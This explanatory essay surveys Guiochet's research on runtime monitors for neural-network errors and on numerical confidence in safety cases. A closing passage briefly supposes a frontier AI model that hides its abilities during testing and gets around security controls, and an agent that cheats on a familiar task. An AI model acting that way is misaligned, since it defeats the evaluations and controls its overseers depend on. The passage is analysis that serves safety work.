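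Machine-learning researchers already had a technique, out-of-distribution detection, for recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. Networks tend to do worse on such inputs, so rejecting them looks like a good way to avoid mistakes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Guiochet is the last of its four authors. They presented the paper to machine-learning researchers at the main AAAI conference in 2023 and added a footnote explaining what "availability" means in the dependability literature.

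An invented example shows the difference. A network classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets 40 of the unfamiliar images and 45 of the 900 familiar ones wrong, for a total of 85 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images rejects all 100. It catches 40 errors, but it also rejects 60 correct answers and misses the 45 errors on familiar images, which are more than half of the total. The ideal monitor that Guérin and colleagues want would reject the 85 wrong answers and accept the other 915.

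They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9% as they increased the brightness further. Nobody can say objectively at which step the images became unfamiliar, although the correct labels show which answers were wrong.

To test how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues combined each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual inputs. Three sets showed kinds of object the network had never learned, three contained distortions such as blur, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Even when the unusual images showed unknown objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's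 errors in most scenarios. It missed a larger share with distortions and attacks, and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure is a poor guide to any real system, because it depends on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. A network might get 7% of familiar images wrong, and it necessarily gets every unknown object wrong. A perfect detector of unknown objects would then miss about 6.5% of all errors if half of the images show unknown objects, but about 39% if only one in ten does. Most deployed systems probably process mostly familiar scenes, so the benchmark is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

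Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the usual benchmark. Developers who rely on that benchmark could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

Outside-the-Box records a network's internal values for the training images and draws the smallest boxes that contain them. It rejects any new input whose values fall outside the boxes. The network gets a few training images wrong (127 out of 50,000 in one case), and these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. When the researchers left them out, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. This small gain takes almost no extra work.

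### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

Most monitors give each prediction a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which to reject it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) investigated how well this works for threats the engineers did not foresee. Guiochet is again one of four authors, and the paper appeared at UAI, another AI conference.

They compared four sets of images for choosing the threshold. One contained only familiar images. The others added examples of the threat that the monitor would later face, examples of eight different threats, or both. Testing each set with 24 monitors, nine threats and two measures of threshold quality took 1,728 experiments.

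Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using both familiar images and examples of the threat the monitor would later face. But monitors exist largely to handle threats that nobody expected, and developers who had examples of a threat would normally use them to train the network. Dang and colleagues therefore question whether earlier published results, which often assumed knowledge of the threat, represent performance in real use.

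Adding a mixture of other threats did not solve the problem. The mixture included both obvious distortions that the network handled correctly and almost invisible attacks that fooled it, so the scores for right and wrong answers were too spread out to give a good threshold. For engineers who do not know what to expect, the best option was to use only familiar images and balance the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers accepted.

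The experiments used small images and simple classification tasks, so the exact ranking may not hold for a car or an aircraft. But the results suggest a new use for hazard analysis. If engineers can identify the likely threats to a system, they can collect examples of them and set the threshold accordingly.

Engineers must also decide what the system does after an alarm, a question most research on these monitors leaves out. Ferreira and colleagues note that complex vehicles usually hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the driver has little time to react, and sudden braking can be dangerous on a motorway, so false alarms reduce safety as well as convenience.

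### Landing an aircraft by camera

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Guiochet's co-authors included researchers from the aerospace company Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

The team combined three monitors. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned approach. Another measures properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejects extreme values. The last uses boxes around the network's internal values to look for signs of an error. To explain what can go wrong, the researchers apply dependability theory directly to machine learning, starting from the fault categories in Avižienis and colleagues' 2004 taxonomy. For example, they treat flying outside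 the planned conditions as an interaction fault, which comes from outside the system.

They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images, under a strict standard for locating the runway. In the table, the three middle columns are percentages of all test images, measured by Dario and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them by division.

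| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected about 41% of all images, and roughly three-quarters of these rejections were false alarms. The error rate on the accepted images was only slightly lower than before. Rejecting images at random would have left it at about 20.2%, so the checks on operating conditions and unfamiliar images did little better than chance in this test. The error monitor was the most selective, which supports Guérin and colleagues' 2022 argument. Dario and colleagues concluded that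 availability was still too low for safety-critical use.

The results were very different when they damaged the images with noise, blur, fog or excessive brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The error monitor missed most of these mistakes, leaving errors on 76.9% of images. The check for unfamiliar images missed none, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the network got right. Rejecting everything is reasonable when a camera is failing, as long as the aircraft has another way to land, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful as one check among several.

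### Putting numbers on a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. A reviewer can doubt the evidence or doubt that it supports the claim. In their SafeComp paper *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) proposed giving both kinds of doubt a number and using these numbers to calculate confidence in the main claim. The work is meant for systems such as autonomous vehicles. Existing standards give no systematic method for these systems, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*.

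The calculation uses belief functions, which separate belief, disbelief and ignorance. For example, someone who cannot see an indicator light clearly might assign 0.2 to its being on, 0.5 to its being off and 0.3 to not knowing. A single probability would not show how much is unknown. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to test a brake further because they know too little about it, or to improve it because they doubt that it works.

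The 2015 model kept only belief and ignorance, on the assumption that no evidence was false. Later work used all three quantities. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, presented at SafeComp, Wang, Guiochet and Motet (2017) asked experts for a decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in it. They converted the answers into belief-function values and tried out the method in a survey of safety experts. LAAS-CNRS also lists a 2022 SafeComp paper by Guiochet and two colleagues on collecting experts' uncertainty and carrying it through an argument.

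A claim that a robot is safe might need two premises, that its scanner detects people and that its brakes stop it in time. If confidence in these premises is 0.9 and 0.8, and both have full weight, the 2015 rule multiplies them and gives the claim a confidence of 0.72. If either premise were enough by itself, the confidence would be 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.98.

The experts can also assign disbelief, say 0.02 to the scanner premise and 0.05 to the brake premise. If the claim is true exactly when both premises are true, and the judgements are independent, belief in the claim is still 0.72. Disbelief is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 0.07, because one false premise makes the claim false. The remaining 0.21 is ignorance, so most of the doubt here comes from missing evidence.

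The 2015 rule also lets engineers give the premises different weights, but confidence in the claim can never exceed the average weight. Reducing one weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore limits confidence to 0.75, even when the evidence for both premises is perfect. Guiochet and colleagues interpret a low weight as doubt about the inference itself, so an engineer who only meant that one premise mattered less would get a misleadingly low result.

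The main objection to such calculations is that they make personal judgements look like measurements. A confidence of 0.9 may come from years of test data or from a guess, and nobody can tell which once it is in the formula. Guiochet and colleagues acknowledged that putting numbers on confidence was "controversial", but replied that the numbers can help engineers find the weak points of an argument. In the robot example, perfect evidence about the brakes would raise confidence from 0.72 to 0.9, while perfect evidence about the scanner would raise it only to 0.8. The brakes therefore deserve attention first, and small changes in the experts' numbers would not alter that conclusion.

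This is a good reply when engineers use the numbers to compare parts of an argument, but it is much weaker when they use a number to decide whether a system is safe enough. Nešić and colleagues (2021), who cite the 2015 paper, describe the idea of accepting a claim once the calculated belief passes a fixed threshold. The exact value then matters, and a few optimistic guesses could change the decision. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, later developed a purely qualitative alternative alongside an improved numerical method.

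### How far the work reaches

Other researchers have taken up both lines of work. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) cites the AAAI paper, although a citation alone does not show agreement. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) uses published methods for handling uncertainty in safety cases to help engineers choose between ways of making machine learning robust. One of Guiochet's regular co-authors led that paper, so it is only weak evidence of influence beyond his circle.

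AI researchers now also propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The idea comes from safety engineering, but it is unclear whether the leading papers on frontier AI cite SafeComp research on confidence, or Guiochet's in particular.

His formulas could overstate confidence in that setting. Suppose a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability and, separately, that security controls would stop the model from using it. If either argument is enough, confidence of 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other again gives a combined 0.98, but only if the arguments are independent. A model that can hide its abilities during testing might also be able to get around the controls, so both arguments could fail together. In that case, 0.98 would be far too high.

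Guiochet's monitoring papers deal with ordinary model errors, unknown objects, changed conditions, faulty sensors and adversarial attacks, in which the hostile party is a person outside the system. None of the papers is about a model that pursues an unwanted goal or resists correction. Dario and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped make reward hacking a standard research topic, but they cite it for the point that neural networks lack robustness.

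The advice to judge monitors by the failures they catch could still be useful for alignment, since an AI agent may cheat on a familiar task. It would be harder to apply there, because Guérin and colleagues had the correct label for every image, and people who supervise an agent's long and complex work often have no correct answers to check it against.

Guiochet's research page at LAAS-CNRS describes this part of his work as a search for defences against threats to autonomous systems and AI-based functions. The robots in his LAAS-CNRS publication list from 2014 to early 2024 include an underwater vehicle, a farm robot and a machine that measures airport lights. Neither the page nor any title in the list mentions alignment or catastrophic risk. No public statement by him on either subject has come to light, but this evidence is narrow, and he may have discussed them in talks or interviews.
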